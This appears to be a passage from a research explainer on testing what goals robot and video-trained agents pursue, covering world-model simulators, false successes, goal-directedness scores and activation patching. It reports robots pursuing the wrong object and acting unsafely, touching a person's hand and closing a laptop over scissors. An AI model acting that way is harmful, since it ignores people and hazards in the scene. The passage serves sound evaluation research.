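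To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers edited the opening image, adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then built the same scenes in reality. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The researchers also measured ranking mistakes with

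$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulator ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate under condition $i$. The result was 0.06, so the worst mistake for each condition involved a real difference of about 6 percentage points on average. Both figures compare only a handful of conditions, which makes them less certain than the large number of trials suggests.

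The videos also showed the policy going for a familiar banana when the researchers asked it to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl. This looks more like competent pursuit of the wrong object than the empty grasp did, but the policy may not have recognized the brush. Swapping the positions of the brush and the banana would show whether the policy was going for the banana or just for that side of the table. Replacing the brush with an object it knew would show whether recognition was the problem.

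The team also looked for unsafe behavior, using a language model to select scenes in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone reveals the danger. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand on the way, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. In both cases, the robot did what the instruction named and disregarded the rest of the scene. This doesn't suggest a goal of causing harm, and it might happen if the robot's demonstrators had rarely worked around hands or scissors.

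Reproducing these failures confirmed dangers the simulator had predicted. To find dangers it missed, researchers would also have to run real trials of scenes where the simulator showed nothing wrong.

### How well simulated scores track real ones

Comparisons with real robots have been encouraging. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model's ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard based on real trials. But Wang and colleagues drew all 20 starting positions for each task from the world model's training distribution, so their result provides little evidence about altered scenes.

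In a harder test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*WorldFailBench*, 2026) ran five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that stood in for reality, and then ran the same policies from the same starting points in seven world models. For each world model, they calculated the correlation between its success rates and RoboTwin's on each task, then averaged over the tasks. The best world model's average was 0.597. Comparing RoboTwin with a second run of itself gave 0.942, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

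Three of these world models had done better on another benchmark, WorldArena, whose results *BWM* (2026) reports.

| World model | Correlation on WorldArena | Correlation on WorldFailBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.173 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.083 |

Both benchmarks compare five policies with RoboTwin. WorldArena uses five versions of one policy that differ in ability, and these are probably easier to rank than WorldFailBench's mix of policies. A near-perfect correlation may therefore depend on which policies the researchers compare.

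Zhang and colleagues also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed sharply from one scene to the other. The world models understated this difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. This kind of error is especially bad for testing goals, because the tests depend on seeing how behavior changes with the scene.

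### Blind spots that the policy and the simulator share

When a simulator has learned from the same kind of video as the policy, its mistakes can hide the policy's mistakes. Suppose a bottle of salad dressing stood in the same place in every recording, and every reach toward that place ended with the bottle in the gripper. The policy learns to reach there, and the simulator learns that reaching there produces a held bottle. If researchers remove the bottle, the policy still reaches there and grasps nothing, but the simulator may show a bottle in the gripper, and the test will count a success. Random simulator errors would sometimes raise the policy's score and sometimes lower it, but this error raises the score in the cases where the policy fails.

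Google DeepMind's simulator made similar errors, sometimes showing an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a world model that showed a robot lifting a milk carton when the robot was supposed to fail. Liu and colleagues also found false successes of this kind. *DreamTrue* (2026) and *GroundedDream* (2026) both found that world models overrate weak policies the most, which makes the gap between weak and strong policies look smaller than it is.

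One explanation, from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *World Models Dream of Success*, is that a model can ignore the action and predict the outcome from the situation alone if the recordings contain only one action for each situation. They relate this to causal confusion in imitation learning. To test for it, they disturbed the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the robot's grip, and ran the altered movements to see which failed. One world model scored 80% of the failures in the successful half of its scale and distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

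Further training on these verified failures, along with altered movements that had still succeeded, reduced the 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs. In one of those runs, the share of successes that the model wrongly predicted as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%, so part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often in general. The method also helped with a real robot arm, where the number of failed attempts whose predicted outcomes looked more like success than failure fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

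Researchers can also repeat a test in a simulator built in a different way, such as one that calculates the physics. This simulator will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same ones the policy makes.

### Three coins in ten levels

Even a perfect simulator would not reveal a policy's goal if researchers only counted successes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model moved through small grids where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached its destination in 98.9% of attempts. But it also picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key, which the success rate does not show. A low success rate would not reveal the goal either, because a robot fails whether it drops the brush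 or prefers the banana.

It is more informative to work out what each possible goal predicts and then compare the predictions with what the policy does. Suppose a policy has learned CoinRun from recordings in which the coin is always at the end of the level, and researchers test it in ten new levels where the coin has moved. Given the policy's skill, "reach the coin" predicts that it will collect 90% of the moved coins. "Reach the end" predicts 20%, since some coins will lie in its way. The policy collects three. The evidence for the end over the coin is

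$$\frac{P(3 \text{ of } 10 \mid \text{end})}{P(3 \text{ of } 10 \mid \text{coin})} = \frac{\binom{10}{3}\,0.2^3 \times 0.8^7}{\binom{10}{3}\,0.9^3 \times 0.1^7} \approx \frac{0.201}{0.00000875} \approx 23{,}000.$$

Someone who had considered the coin 100 times as likely as the end should now favor the end by about 230 to 1.

But the calculation compares only two hypotheses, and both could be wrong. Perhaps the policy goes for nearby coins and otherwise runs to the end. Suppose the coin was nearby in exactly the three levels where the policy collected it, and that this rule predicts a 90% chance of collecting a nearby coin and a 10% chance of collecting a distant one. The probability of the exact pattern of results is then $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Under "reach the end", which had seemed the better hypothesis, it is $0.2^3 \times 0.8^7 \approx 0.0017$, about 200 times lower. The total of three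 coins would not reveal this difference. Researchers who thought of the rule after seeing the results would need to test it on new levels, because some rule will fit any ten outcomes.

The policy might also be pursuing the coin but be unable to make the jumps needed to reach it in its new positions. The 90% prediction assumed that its skills were intact, so the researchers should check separately whether the jumps are the problem, for example by removing the obstacles.

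This approach also has theoretical limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an agent's past behavior can predict what it will do in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides its actions.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the comparison of predictions into a general score. They ask how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues some utility function $U$ (a numerical rating of outcomes) than by guessing at random:

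$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model policy that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. Because the measure uses the best-fitting $\beta$, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

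In their example, a mouse has cheese on one side and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best model policy predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both are equally predictable from where the cheese is.

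MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small grid world with a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy act at random more often and when they enlarged the target area. Reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to reach it.

Researchers can't calculate the score from recordings alone, because they need to run other policies in the same environment. They therefore can't score the people in web videos, but they could score a policy trained to imitate them, although the calculation may be impractical in an environment as large as Minecraft. The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers include. If they include the policy's own actions, any policy that never acts at random can get the maximum score, since its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does.

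More seriously for video-trained agents, the score describes behavior only in the situations where researchers measure it. In levels with the coin at the end, a policy would score equally well for pursuing the coin and for pursuing the end of the level. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that any goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and the score gives no way to choose among these descriptions. The paper also points out that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to one another, as players do in many games shown in web footage.

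### Moving the cheese inside the network

Another way to test for a goal is to leave the scene unchanged and change what the network represents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

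In about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was. This is a real example of behavior like the untested rule in the coin example. Using three distances, the researchers could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the length of the path, which suggests that the network pursued the cheese because it looked close.

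About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 small maps of activity. In 11 of them, activity was high wherever the cheese was. At the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 maps with the ones the network produced for a different maze. The network's preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control for other effects of the replacement.

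When the researchers then raised one of the layer's 32,768 values, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the network's usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 maps did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

Mini and colleagues describe the maps as representations of a goal. The experiment is strong evidence that the maps influence where the network goes, but they may represent only where the cheese is, with the tendency to approach it stored elsewhere. Similarly, telling a hungry person there is food in the kitchen changes where they go without changing what they want. A policy trained on Minecraft footage would be harder to study, since it may have no map that researchers can recognize by eye.

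### A test sequence for a video-trained agent

Suppose developers want a video-trained Minecraft agent to make tools but suspect that it pursues only wood. They could test this in the following steps, writing down what each explanation predicts before each one.

1. Vary the scene. They check that the agent can open chests and craft, then start it with plenty of logs, or in a desert with logs in a chest. They also change the terrain and whether the logs or the crafting table is closer. If the agent gathers more wood than it can use from many unfamiliar starting points, a fixed routine becomes an unlikely explanation.
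2. Vary the apparent demonstrator. They fill the agent's memory with a few seconds of play by someone collecting as much wood as possible, or by someone making tools, with both clips ending in the same scene. If the agent hoards wood only after the first clip, it is probably continuing the behavior of the player in the clip. If it does so after both, the tendency more likely comes from its weights.
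3. Vary the instruction, if the agent accepts one. They ask for a pickaxe, for wood and for something unrelated, each in several wordings that name outcomes and not actions.
4. Vary the reward. They retrain a copy of the agent with a reward for tools only and make sure that it earns this reward many times. They then offer both the copy and the original a choice between many pairs of items, as Brown and Young did with objects in mazes, to see whether the preference for wood survives.
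5. Inspect the internals. They look for activity that tracks nearby logs, replace it with activity from a scene where the logs are elsewhere, and see whether the agent changes direction. As in the maze study, a replacement from a scene with the logs in the same place serves as the control. Finding a plan for gathering wood would not be enough, since networks can contain plans that they don't follow.

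For a robot, developers could run the early steps in generated video and then repeat a random sample on real hardware. The sample should include attempts that succeeded in the simulator, because they would hide any blind spot the simulator shares with the policy.

The steps may also point to different goals. The maze network would look as if it were seeking the cheese if it were tested only with the cheese nearby, and as if it were seeking the corner if the cheese were always far away. With an agent like that, developers would do better to find out when each goal appears than to look for a single one.
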